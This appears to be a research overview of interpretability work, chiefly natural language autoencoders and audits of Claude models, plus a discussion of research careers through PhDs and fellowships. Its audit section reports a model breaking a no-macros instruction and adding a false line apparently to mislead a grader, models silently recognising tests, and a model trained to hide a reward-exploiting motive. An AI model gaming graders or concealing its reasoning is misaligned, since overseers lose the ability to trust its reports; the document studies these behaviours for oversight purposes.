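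With more training, the rate of false claims in Anthropic's NLAs stayed about the same, while the quality of the writing declined. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that in NLAs for three families of open models, unsupported details increased with training, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. It proposes having the reconstructor learn the whole range of activations that an explanation could describe, instead of a single best guess. This slowed the growth in unsupported details without making the explanations less useful.

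*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that an NLA's reconstructions can improve while its explanations become less useful. Dan Mossing had also co-written the original paper. He and Bazzani trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested them throughout training. Every score rose over the first 100 rounds. Over the next 400, the reconstructions kept improving, but the explanations revealed less about how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser had replaced this information with details that helped the reconstructor more.

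They also tried rewarding the verbaliser for true claims, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8. Doing this from the start made the explanations vague, since a vague claim is rarely false. Using the reward only for fifty rounds at the end of training worked much better. It made the claims about the text considerably more accurate and barely lowered most other scores.

### What NLAs found in audits

Anthropic first used NLAs in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the NLA explanations repeatedly referred to Russian, starting before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible clue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and then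 found such examples in the data.

In another case, the researchers gave the model a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and gone back to that answer. An attribution graph, the kind of map Gurnee's team had developed, supported this account.

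The most worrying example came from Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. It was told to do a task without macros, but it used one anyway and added a line to its code saying it hadn't. The model never mentioned a grader in what it wrote, but the NLA explanations did, and they described the line as a way to mislead the grader. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers later used NLAs during the training of Opus 4.8 and found more cases of apparent reasoning about a grader.

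NLAs also allow causal interventions, which bring the work closer to what Kantamneni and Marks each did with Tegmark. When Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, the explanation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference:

Δ = reconstruction from edited text − reconstruction from original text

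They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at that point. The edit worked about half the time, producing lines that ended in "mouse" or "house", though some were odd.

Because the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", the intervention may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference as before. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This is good evidence that the activation carried information about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but say it could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief.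 The setting was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Gurnee's team had used the Jacobian lens to look for such recognition in Claude, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure how common it was. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated explanations for them, and counted the response as test-aware if at least one explanation referred to an evaluation.

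Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that by this measure the model was aware of being tested in 16% of cases on a coding test of destructive actions, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

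No one can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. When they added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations, the rate rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they subtracted the direction. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations in that experiment.

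Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial-looking prompts, or of the usual format of a benchmark, would have changed in the same way. I think they are right about the realism experiment, so the percentages shouldn't be read as how often the model believed it was in a test. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it was being tested in more cases than the NLA flagged, and even explanations for tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention testing. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware.

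### An audit with a known answer

For a test with a known answer, the researchers used a version of Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden motive, which was to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. It had learned about these biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study, and it acted on them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, while concealing why.

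An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to work out the motive behind this behaviour. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found explanations that described it as a known bias of reward models. SAEs revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

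When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, it did well by searching, and the NLA gave it no advantage. The NLA's usefulness also depended on the layer. An NLA for a later layer produced text about specific biases but not about reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. Even with the right layer, the agent failed more than five times out of six.

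### Could the auditor have guessed?

As a student, Kantamneni found that apparent successes for SAEs disappeared when he compared them with better baselines. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026), which Marks supervised and Kantamneni advised on, raises a similar problem for NLAs. It examines whether interpretability tools help predict how a model's behaviour will change when someone edits the prompt.

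In one of their examples, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They collected many cases like this from real conversations, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with the help of an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either model studied. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another Claude model searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools.

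The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. They explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why the tools do better on models with implanted secrets. A secret word stands out because it appears nowhere in the text, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, among many other possible causes.

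They also revisited four case studies from the NLA paper, including the Russian answers and the rigged calculator. Opus could guess the cause of each from a description of the behaviour, without an NLA. This weakens the claim that NLAs are good at producing new hypotheses, though people who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing much easier.

Bazzani and Mossing found that NLAs do add information for at least one weak reader. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's native language or the period of a book from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the original text. Opus 4.8 could do much better than Qwen from the text alone, but someone auditing the most capable model would have no stronger model to use.

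### Choosing between a probe and a paragraph

| | Linear probe | Activation oracle | NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher chooses | A property and labelled examples | A question | Only which activations to read |
| What comes out | A score | An answer | A short passage of text |
| What training rewards | Correct labels | Correct answers to questions with known answers | An accurate reconstruction |
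| A common way to go wrong | Detecting something correlated with the property | Guessing from the question | Adding false details |

Marks and Tegmark had to decide to look for truth before they could train a probe for it. An NLA can reveal something that nobody had thought to look for, such as "the user is secretly Russian", which few auditors would have trained a probe to detect. But the NLA's verbaliser is a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activation's values, so it has much less capacity to add anything. Researchers can also measure a probe's error rate on new labelled examples, which nobody can do for an NLA's claims about a model's private reasoning.

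NLAs also take more compute than the probes that Engels worked on at Google DeepMind, which add almost no compute even when they monitor every prompt. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply one to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. NLAs also can't describe the geometry of representations or the algorithm a model uses, so they would be a poor tool for finding something like the number helix that Kantamneni studied at MIT.

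Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. This worked for the Russian answers because the researchers could search the training data. Šekrst and Geld point out that testing is hardest for hidden goals and deception, where there may be no independent record of the truth. A probe could sometimes provide part of the test. If an NLA suggested that a model was treating certain users as Russian, researchers could train a probe on conversations where they knew the user's language and test it on new ones. They could then intervene along the probe's direction to see whether the language of the answer changed.

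## Did these researchers carry the group's style into industry, or was it there already?

Gurnee, Marks, Engels and Kantamneni may have brought a way of working from MIT to their employers, or Anthropic and Google DeepMind may already have worked that way and hired people who shared their taste. Either would explain why former co-authors of Tegmark's now run probes and interventions on commercial models, so we need evidence that fits one explanation much better than the other. Publication dates are the simplest such evidence, because a company can't have learned from a new employee what its own staff had published years earlier.

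### Toy models and probes before 2023

Anthropic released *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) about a year before Gurnee or Marks published anything with Tegmark. The small networks in the study had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. If the features were active most of the time, a network kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. If they were rarely active, it stored more features than it had dimensions, often with their directions arranged in triangles, pentagons or other regular shapes. The switch between these two behaviors could be abrupt, and the researchers called it a phase change, a term from physics.

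Anthropic already had toy models, geometry and some of the vocabulary of physics. The researchers thank Adam Jermyn, whom they list apart from the company's staff, for insights into the mathematics of the toy problem. He later co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing papers, which Gurnee and colleagues built on. Anthropic seems to have gained a colleague who already liked its kind of research, with no apparent help from Tegmark's group.

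Neel Nanda co-wrote an Anthropic paper on transformer circuits in 2021, began working on modular addition as an independent project in 2022, and only later joined Google DeepMind. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out in full how a small transformer does modular addition by adding angles, a method later called the Clock. They checked this by reading the weights and by removing particular frequencies from the network. They also found that the network builds this algorithm gradually and then clears away what it had memorised, so the sudden improvement in grokking comes at the end of a slow process.

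The MIT group's *The Clock and the Pizza* started from that result. By February 2023, *A Toy Model of Universality* had extended the result to other operations, such as reordering a list. For that task, the network can represent each reordering as a matrix, and multiplying two matrices gives the effect of one reordering followed by the other.

Nanda had also anticipated part of the quantization model. In 2022 he speculated that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small, sudden improvements, and that scaling laws might follow from the statistics of a network's circuits. When he trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers, its predictions for each digit of the answer improved abruptly, at different times. In 2023 Michaud and colleagues expressed a similar idea in formulas and tested it.

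But Nanda had read the MIT group too. *Towards Understanding Grokking*, the 2022 paper by Liu, Michaud, Tegmark and others, found that grokking is an intermediate state between memorisation and comprehension, and Nanda compared one of his results with that finding. The two sides were exchanging ideas before any of the four worked at either company.

Probes are older still. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, who trained a linear classifier on each layer of an image network and found that deeper layers separated the classes better. In 2019 Hewitt and Manning used a linear probe to look for grammar in language models. After a single linear transformation of the word vectors, the squared distance between two words roughly matched the number of steps between them in the sentence's syntax tree. This study of representation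 geometry came four years before Gurnee and Tegmark's maps, so researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't need Tegmark's students to introduce them to probes.

### Who noticed the curves?

The stronger case that researchers brought the group's style from MIT concerns circles and helices. Gurnee co-wrote the paper on weekday circles, and within a year of finishing his PhD he published a study of a curve in Claude. The two studies may be connected.

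However, his co-author Joshua Batson had been thinking about such curves since at least May 2023, when he and Chris Olah wrote a short note at Anthropic on a toy model of "feature manifolds". The note came out five months before Gurnee's first paper with Tegmark and almost two years before Gurnee finished his doctorate. Gurnee and colleagues credit it with predicting the ripples they later found in Claude's character counts. They also compare their ten counting features to curve detectors, units in image networks that Olah and others described in 2020. Each curve detector responds to curves within a particular range of angles, much as each counting feature responds to a range of counts.

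Researchers with no obvious tie to Tegmark's group or Anthropic also found similar shapes. Adam Yedidia reported in July 2023 that GPT-2's vectors for token positions form a helix. In June 2024, eight months before Kantamneni and Tegmark's paper on addition, Zhou and colleagues described language models that add numbers using periodic features. Since others were finding these patterns too, Anthropic would probably have studied them without hiring anyone from MIT.

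There is one sign that the MIT group influenced Anthropic through its papers before any of the hires. In July 2024, Olah wrote a note on what "multidimensional feature" should mean, about two months after Engels and colleagues released their paper on features that need more than one dimension. The timing suggests that Anthropic's researchers were following the MIT work, though Olah's interest in the subject predated the paper.

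### What the citations are for

The line-breaking paper lists 79 references. Tegmark co-wrote eight of them, three with Gurnee. Olah, who is an author of the line-breaking paper, co-wrote 13. Tegmark's eight include two studies that had little to do with curves. In one, Lad, Gurnee and others experimented with removing layers from language models. In the other, Li, Michaud and others studied how SAE features are arranged.

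| Paper with Tegmark | Was Gurnee an author? | What the line-breaking paper cites it for |
|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | Yes | The idea of a feature with several dimensions, and examples of curved ones |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Yes | An example of a naturally continuous quantity |
| Lad and colleagues | Yes | What the early layers of a model do |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | No | Helices for numbers |
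| Zhong and colleagues | No | The geometry of numbers in toy models |
| Marks and Tegmark | No | An example of geometry, for truth |
| Li and colleagues | No | An example of geometry, for SAE features |
| Michaud and colleagues | No | An earlier sighting of the line-breaking skill |

Eight of 79 citations is a lot for one university group, but most are to related findings rather than to methods the team adopted. Gurnee and colleagues describe a 2025 theory of feature manifolds by Modell and colleagues, which didn't come from Tegmark's group, as perhaps the most relevant work. They single out Doug Finkbeiner, a member of Anthropic's team, for discussions of the ripples.

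Citations like these do little to separate the two explanations. Suppose the paper had a 95% chance of citing the number helix if Gurnee brought the group's style with him, and a 90% chance if Anthropic came to the subject independently. The second figure is high because any careful author writing about curves for numbers would probably cite it. Finding the citation then multiplies the odds that Gurnee brought the style with him by 95/90, or about 1.06. These percentages are invented, but more realistic ones would have to be much further apart for the citation to be informative.

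Michaud and colleagues at Goodfire had argued that SAEs might behave badly when a feature lies on a curve, using more and more units to cut it into finer pieces. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this by comparing feature dictionaries of three sizes. All three divided the character counts into very similar ranges, so the problem did not seem to arise there. Gurnee and colleagues would have had less reason to frame the result this way without Michaud's argument, so he influenced the work even though he is not known to have worked at Anthropic.

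The second concerns the simulation of attracting and repelling points that reproduces the ripples. In three dimensions, it produces a curve like the seam of a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues match this curve to shapes that Engels's group and Modell's had found for quantities such as the years of the twentieth century. They were using an Anthropic theory to explain a result from MIT.

The two later Anthropic papers cite starting points outside Tegmark's group. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and his co-authors present the Jacobian lens as a refinement of the logit lens and borrow their questions from neuroscience. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues place natural language autoencoders in a line of research on models that describe activations in words, and none of the predecessors they name in that line came from Tegmark's group. They also mention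 a 2023 design that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had arrived at independently and called a "consistency lens".

The acknowledgements are more suggestive. In them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name seven people whose early conversations and writing inspired the work. At least two of the seven had published with Tegmark, namely Gurnee and Asher Parker-Sartori, who wrote the 2025 paper on narrow AI with Michaud and Tegmark. The acknowledgements don't record what either contributed, and a conversation between colleagues may have nothing to do with where they studied.

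### Lessons from the companies

Company researchers also taught the MIT students, and this influence is better documented than the reverse. Gurnee learned to probe language models with Nanda, who had worked on Anthropic's circuits research. Their first paper together, on finding the few neurons that encode a concept, came out in May 2023. Gurnee's first paper with Tegmark, which mapped cities and dates in Llama-2, followed that October.

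The attention probe is the clearest case of a method passing from MIT students to a company. But Engels and Kantamneni introduced it in the SAE study they did under Nanda, so his team at Google DeepMind knew about it before Engels joined.

The group also used tools from the companies, such as Anthropic's superposition model and the SAEs that Nanda's team had released. If the students' later work fits in with industry research, that is partly because they were already using industry's tools at MIT.

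The teams moved away from the MIT style, which suggests that the newcomers did not change how their teams work. At Google DeepMind, the turn to pragmatic interpretability began before Engels became an employee. Anthropic describes a similar change on its interpretability team's web page. The team's early work mapped the mechanisms inside models, and it now increasingly applies its methods to real models and explains in plain language how they work. Kantamneni's work on natural language autoencoders belongs to this newer programme and has little in common with his number helix.

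Gurnee is the most likely to have brought the group's style with him, but even his line-breaking study depended on Anthropic's feature dictionaries. The team had first tried to work without them to test their value. He and his colleagues also warn that describing a curve by hand takes a researcher a lot of time and becomes difficult when the concept isn't a known quantity such as a count. A company that wants to audit a whole model has good reason to prefer methods that scale better.

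He also brought an interest in neuroscience. In 2024, while still a student, he co-wrote a paper on applying ideas from that field to neural networks, so his comparisons between Claude and the brain have roots in his own earlier work, though not particularly in Tegmark's group.

### Methods that stayed behind

This industry work shows little influence from three of the group's most distinctive projects: MIPS, which extracts a program from a small network; the search for symbolic formulas, as in AI Feynman; and Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs). The line-breaking paper has 79 references and cites nothing on any of them. The main papers the four have worked on since they were hired cover line breaks, the workspace, natural language autoencoders, Gemini's probes and DiffusionGemma, and none of them turns a language model into verified code or a formula. Other teams at the companies may have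 tried such methods.

KANs suit a different problem. An ordinary network multiplies each input by a weight, whereas a KAN learns a curve for each connection and adds up the results. If two curves turn out to be squares and the next one a square root, a person can read off the formula

√(x² + y²)

But this works only if the model was trained as a KAN. Interpretability teams at the companies study transformers that their colleagues have already trained, and they can't replace the architecture just to get a readable formula.

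The line-breaking study shows a different obstacle to extracting verified code. After a long investigation, Gurnee and colleagues still couldn't say how Haiku deals with uncertainty in its own count, or with documents whose line width changes, even though a programmer could write a line-wrapping function in a few minutes. They therefore had no complete algorithm to translate into code, let alone prove correct. They could find the character count, change it and predict some of the model's mistakes, which was enough for their purposes.

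None of Liu, Michaud, Liao and Lad, who worked on these methods, is known to be at either company. The methods may have failed to spread because nobody took them there, or because the companies had little use for them and hired people with other skills, and we can't tell which from these four careers.

### What four careers can show

One well-documented case can support some claims about cause. Engels started his search for better Gemini probes from a design he had helped invent as a student, and the documents record each step. The claim that Tegmark's group changed how Anthropic or Google DeepMind does interpretability is much broader and depends on what those teams would have done without the hires.

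In 2023 Euan Ong co-wrote *Successor Heads* without Tegmark or his students. The paper describes attention heads that move a language model from one item in an ordered series to the next, for example from Monday to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues published their work on weekday circles the following year. Ong now works with Kantamneni at Anthropic. A researcher could evidently reach the same subject and employer by another route, although we can't tell from one example how common that is.

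The four cases are also not independent. All four researchers went through MATS as well as working with Tegmark, and three worked with Nanda before joining a company, so comparing them cannot separate Tegmark's influence from that of MATS. A better test would compare MATS fellows with similar interests who did and did not work with Tegmark, looking at the topics and methods they chose in their first year or two at a company.

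## What does this path say about universities as a training ground?

The four people who went from Tegmark's circle to Anthropic and Google DeepMind all spent years in graduate school and also went through MATS, so their careers can't show how well either kind of training works alone. Their careers are still useful for checking some of the claims researchers make about training. Researchers largely disagree about whether a newcomer gains most from years of freedom at a university, a few months with a good mentor, or a job at a company with the best models.

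### Freedom, speed or access

In ajcwebdev's *AI in Academia with Eric Michaud*, an interview near the end of his PhD, Michaud compared moving to industry with staying in academia. According to the interview's summary, companies have vastly more computing power, but academic freedom can encourage inventive theory. His quantization model is a good example of such theory, and he tested it on a toy task and on models that anyone could download. He also said it is hard to find the resources for larger experiments.

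A doctoral student with a scholarship can also spend a year on the open-ended play with toy models that Ziming Liu recommends. A company's safety team would find that harder to justify.

The case for shorter training depends partly on how soon very capable AI arrives. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd gave 2033 as a reasonable central estimate for human-level AI, with about a 20% chance by 2028. (MATS sponsors the podcast, and the host has donated to MATS.) Kidd said that the sooner it arrives, the less time people have to do the technical research that needs to come first. Someone who began a five-year doctorate in the autumn of 2026 would finish in 2031, two years before Kidd's central estimate and three years after 2028.

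Kidd still sees value in slow, basic research. When the host asked whether the field had room for people who want to understand models completely, Kidd said there was plenty. He said AI systems might later do decades of technical work in a short time, and they would have an easier start if people had already advanced the basic ideas. If he is right, a university project that looks too slow today could still be useful.

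Neel Nanda made the best case for companies in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that people in industry can join larger projects with more resources, and that they often learn more engineering, including how to work in a codebase that hundreds of other people are changing at once, which is hard to practise elsewhere. His team is also better placed than outsiders to get a safety technique into Gemini, because its members can work directly with the model and know which evaluations matter to their colleagues.

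But Nanda thinks the differences between teams usually matter more than the difference between academia and industry, and he doesn't claim that companies always train people better. Some teams give newcomers little autonomy or want them only as engineers.

### Should a student finish the doctorate?

Nanda has only an undergraduate degree, and he joked to 80,000 Hours that the most important thing in his career was not wasting five years on a PhD. His serious advice is that students should treat a PhD as a place to gain skills. He thinks many wrongly assume they have to finish it, and that a student offered a research job that would teach her more should take a leave of absence or drop out.

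Nanda had recently followed this advice as an employer. He was already convinced that Josh Engels was excellent and persuaded him to leave MIT "a few years early" to join Google DeepMind, which is why Engels's 2025 thesis was for a master's degree. Nanda admits that he is very biased on the subject, and he also gained a researcher from Engels's move.

His main argument for a PhD is that the field needs people who can set new research agendas. A doctoral student can work on almost anything, and supervisors often don't mind, whereas managers in industry are less likely to allow this. Some researchers he respects recommend a doctorate because they think being left alone to find a research direction is one of the best ways to learn how to do it.

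Students often get little support along with their freedom, and Nanda knows many who were miserable. Famous supervisors can be the worst choice because they have no time. Some delay their students' graduation to keep them working. He suggests privately asking a supervisor's current students how much time they get and what they would change.

Nanda's account of how people learn research also helps to explain what a short programme can and can't teach. A programmer finds out within minutes or hours whether her code works. Feedback on an experiment's design takes days or weeks, and it can take months to find out whether a project was a good idea. A fellow with ten weeks gets plenty of practice at writing code but may complete only one project, while a doctoral student can complete several and learn from her bad choices.

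Some feedback takes even longer. *A Toy Model of Universality*, which extended Nanda's work on modular addition, needed two follow-up papers to correct its errors. According to Wiblin, Nanda said earlier in the same conversation that he thought he believed the third paper but wasn't entirely sure.

A mentor's better judgement can make up for some of the time a fellow lacks. Nanda puts his MATS fellows in pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. He often doesn't read their code, and spends the meetings on what to try next and which results to doubt. This seems to work well for producing papers, but a fellow can finish a good project without learning how to choose one. For instance, Engels and Kantamneni led the work on their study of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), while Nanda set its direction.

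People can learn to choose a research project without doing a doctorate. Nanda chose to study modular addition himself, as an independent researcher without a PhD, and Tegmark's students built on his results.

### What the fellowships offer

Fellowships now pay well enough to compete with both universities and ordinary jobs. MATS ran its first autumn programme in 2026 as it moved to three programmes a year. Anthropic planned its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. According to its current page for applicants, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. The pay in the table's second column comes from Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The possible extension in the first column comes from MATS's home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*.

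| | MATS, autumn 2026 | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | 4 months |
| Pay | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $3,850 a week |
| Computing budget | $8,000 a month | About $15,000 a month |
| Mentors | Researchers at AI companies, non-profits and elsewhere | Researchers at Anthropic |
| Experience in machine learning | Not necessary | Not necessary |

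At Anthropic, mentors propose projects, and fellows choose one and develop it with them. This saves fellows months of looking for a good question, but Nanda thinks a doctorate may teach that part of research better.

The fellowship doesn't depend much on access to Claude. Fellows mainly use open models and public services, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice for its graduate students. Some projects go beyond these. Kit Fraser-Taliente, for example, invented natural language autoencoders as a fellow and tested them with colleagues on several Claude models. But for most fellows the main advantages must be the mentor, the money and the chance of a job. A university could offer much of this if company researchers agreed to help supervise its students, as Nanda did with Engels and Kantamneni.

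It is also hard to separate the effects of a fellowship's training from those of its selection. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 programme, according to an analysis of its selection process. In an older forum comment, Kidd put the acceptance rate at about 15% and wrote that many of the applicants MATS rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers. According to the introduction to his podcast interview, applicants need, in practice, some research to show. Many of them presumably did that research at a university.

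The scoring system for the summer programme favoured people who were already close to the field. For empirical projects, half of an applicant's score came from research skills, 35% from technical execution and 15% from soft skills. The reviewers' system then multiplied the research part by 1 for directly relevant experience and by 0.6 for distant experience. Suppose two applicants both have 80 out of 100 on every part. The one with relevant experience keeps her score of 80, while the other gets

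0.5 × (0.6 × 80) + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 80 = 64

Only the top 600 or so went through to the last stage. Samuel Marks joined MATS in the summer of 2022, while finishing a doctorate in pure mathematics. Under the 2026 rules, his background would probably have counted against him. MATS still encourages applications from technical researchers who are new to machine learning, and a strong enough candidate could overcome that disadvantage, but it looks harder now to get in the way Marks did.

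### How many people stay in the field?

Most of the available figures come from the programmes themselves, and they measure different things.

| Group | Sample | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni of the first four MATS programmes | 72 replies, a response rate of 46% | 49% in alignment jobs or internships, 29% doing independent alignment research | MATS's own survey, 2024 |
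| MATS alumni who finished before 2025 | Number not given | 80% work directly in AI safety or security | MATS |
| Anthropic fellows from past cohorts | Number not given | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time | Anthropic |
| Alumni and current fellows of nine programmes, including MATS | 647 profiles | About 80% of alumni still work in AI safety | An outside count |
| People Nanda had mentored by mid-2025 | About 50 | Seven at frontier AI companies | The interviewer's estimate |
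| Former IAIFI fellows | 8 | Three assistant professors, two at AI companies | IAIFI |

The 2024 survey, which Richards reported for MATS, received replies from 72 people, or 46% of about 157 alumni. Of those, 56 (78%) said they were working on alignment in some form. Because so many alumni didn't reply, the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if all of the non-respondents had left the field, to 90%, if they had all stayed. The survey also counts independent researchers, some of whom may have been living on short grants while they looked for a job.

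In a notice about its 2026 programmes, MATS applies the newer figure of 80% only to alumni who graduated before 2025. Its home page gives the same percentage for alumni in general, next to a total of more than 527 researchers trained. Leaving out recent fellows is reasonable because they may still be looking for work, but a reader of the home page wouldn't know they were excluded.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay's count from outside the programmes, gives a similar percentage. Clay collected his data from LinkedIn, so it omits people who didn't mention the fellowship there. He had no formal definition of working in AI safety and judged by eye, with some help from AI tools. He calls the result directional, and several readers were surprised that it was so high.

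Anthropic's 35% figure is easier to define, since a person either joined the company or didn't. But Anthropic chooses both the fellows and the employees, so the figure partly measures how well it picks people it later wants to hire. A four-month fellowship also works as a long job interview, which a university department can't offer its students.

The figure for Nanda's mentees may overlap with the count for Tegmark's group. Gurnee, Engels and Kantamneni worked with both Nanda and Tegmark, so a fellowship and a university could each list them as successes. Nanda's MATS page now puts the number of fellows he has worked with at about 60.

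Most of the eight former IAIFI fellows have stayed in research outside the companies. Three are assistant professors, two are postdocs, and one is a research scientist at a place listed as PSI. Eight people are far too few to estimate how often fellows stay in such research.

None of these figures shows what would have happened without the programme. Clay calls this the most important open question and says he hasn't found a way to answer it. In his forum comment, Kidd described one plausible alternative, in which junior researchers apply for grants, move to a city with many AI safety organisations and hope that a mentor answers their emails. He also wrote that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than an internal one.

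Tegmark's students were in a much better position because they already had a supervisor, a salary and colleagues with similar interests. MATS mainly gave them access to Nanda, which would explain why it could matter to them even if it taught them few basic skills.

The 2025 alumni survey in the MATS analysis gives some support to this explanation. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three have more to do with getting a job than with learning, and together they were mentioned more than twice as often as skill. The 123 respondents chose to take part, so people with good experiences are probably over-represented.

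### What the cases support

MATS and MIT can both reasonably claim credit for Gurnee's career. At MATS, he worked with Nanda on extracting concepts from superposition. The fellowship introduced him to Nanda's methods, and without it he might have written a thesis on operations research. He then spent about two more years finishing his doctorate at MIT, which gave him time to write most of the papers on his record when Anthropic hired him.

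Kantamneni's case is the clearest evidence that a researcher doesn't need a doctorate to work on interpretability at Anthropic. This fits with what Nanda told 80,000 Hours, that employers care little about where a paper was written if it is good and relevant to frontier language models. A famous university mainly makes them more likely to read it. But Kantamneni wrote his papers at a university, with two experienced supervisors, so his case is a stronger argument for leaving a PhD early than for skipping graduate school.

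Marks started to retrain at MATS before he had his mathematics doctorate, but he did his research on circuits in language models later, as a postdoc in David Bau's university group. People who compare doctorates with fellowships tend to forget postdocs, which can give a trained researcher from another field a salary and a year or more to change direction. A ten-week fellowship would have given Marks much less time.

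Engels left his doctorate early and went on to lead a paper on DiffusionGemma at Google DeepMind, so leaving doesn't seem to have stopped him from doing substantial research. By Nanda's own argument for PhDs, Engels may have missed the chance to develop his own research agenda, but it is impossible to know whether he would have developed one with a few more years at MIT.

People also move from fellowships back to universities. MATS lists the "MIT Tegmark Group" among the places its alumni have gone. Johannes Treutlein went from MATS to a computer science doctorate at Berkeley, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. Logan Riggs, another former fellow, co-wrote an early paper on using SAEs to find features in language models, and MATS presents that paper as a product of the programme. He later wrote with Engels and Tegmark about what SAEs leave out.

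### Who trains the next group?

When young researchers leave for companies, universities lose people who might have become supervisors. Of the five students once listed on the page of Tegmark's AI safety group, only Liu is known to have become a professor. He can supervise doctoral students for five years and let them choose a subject that no company would fund.

The people who left still teach. Engels mentors MATS fellows, and Marks has supervised projects by fellows at MATS and Anthropic, including one on activation oracles. A mentor who spends an evening a week on this can help more beginners than a professor with a small group. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he could manage eight at a time. But a fellow who wants several years of supervision still has to find a professor, and every strong candidate who leaves before applying for academic jobs makes a professor a little harder to find.

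The new arrangement also depends on the goodwill of AI companies, which employ many of MATS's mentors, and of donors, who pay for the programme. If a company told its researchers to stop mentoring outsiders, MATS would lose some of its best-known mentors at once. A professor's post is more secure, and a university doesn't need a company's permission to admit a student.

Some of the people who train for safety research end up building more capable models instead. In the 2024 survey, 1.4% of respondents said they worked on AI capabilities. MATS later listed three such alumni, two of whom worked at Anthropic at least partly on pretraining, the main stage of a model's training. Clay estimated that around 30 of the fellows in his data, about 4.5%, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. These numbers are small but could rise as the fellowships widen. Anthropic now offers fellowship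 tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

Another drawback is that companies decide what to publish. The papers by Gurnee, Kantamneni, Engels and Marks show that a lot of the work is published, but outsiders can't tell how much isn't. Nanda said that some of the evaluations that matter most at Google DeepMind aren't public. A university researcher may therefore improve a method on a test that nobody at the company uses.

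He advises outsiders to produce work convincing enough for a company's safety team to spend time on it, and to talk to the team throughout the project. He suggests contacting someone who joined recently rather than a busy team leader. This is practical advice for getting a technique into a product, but it is weaker as a plan for a whole field, because the companies would then have a large say in which academic work matters, including work that criticises their models.

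### Access to models and computing

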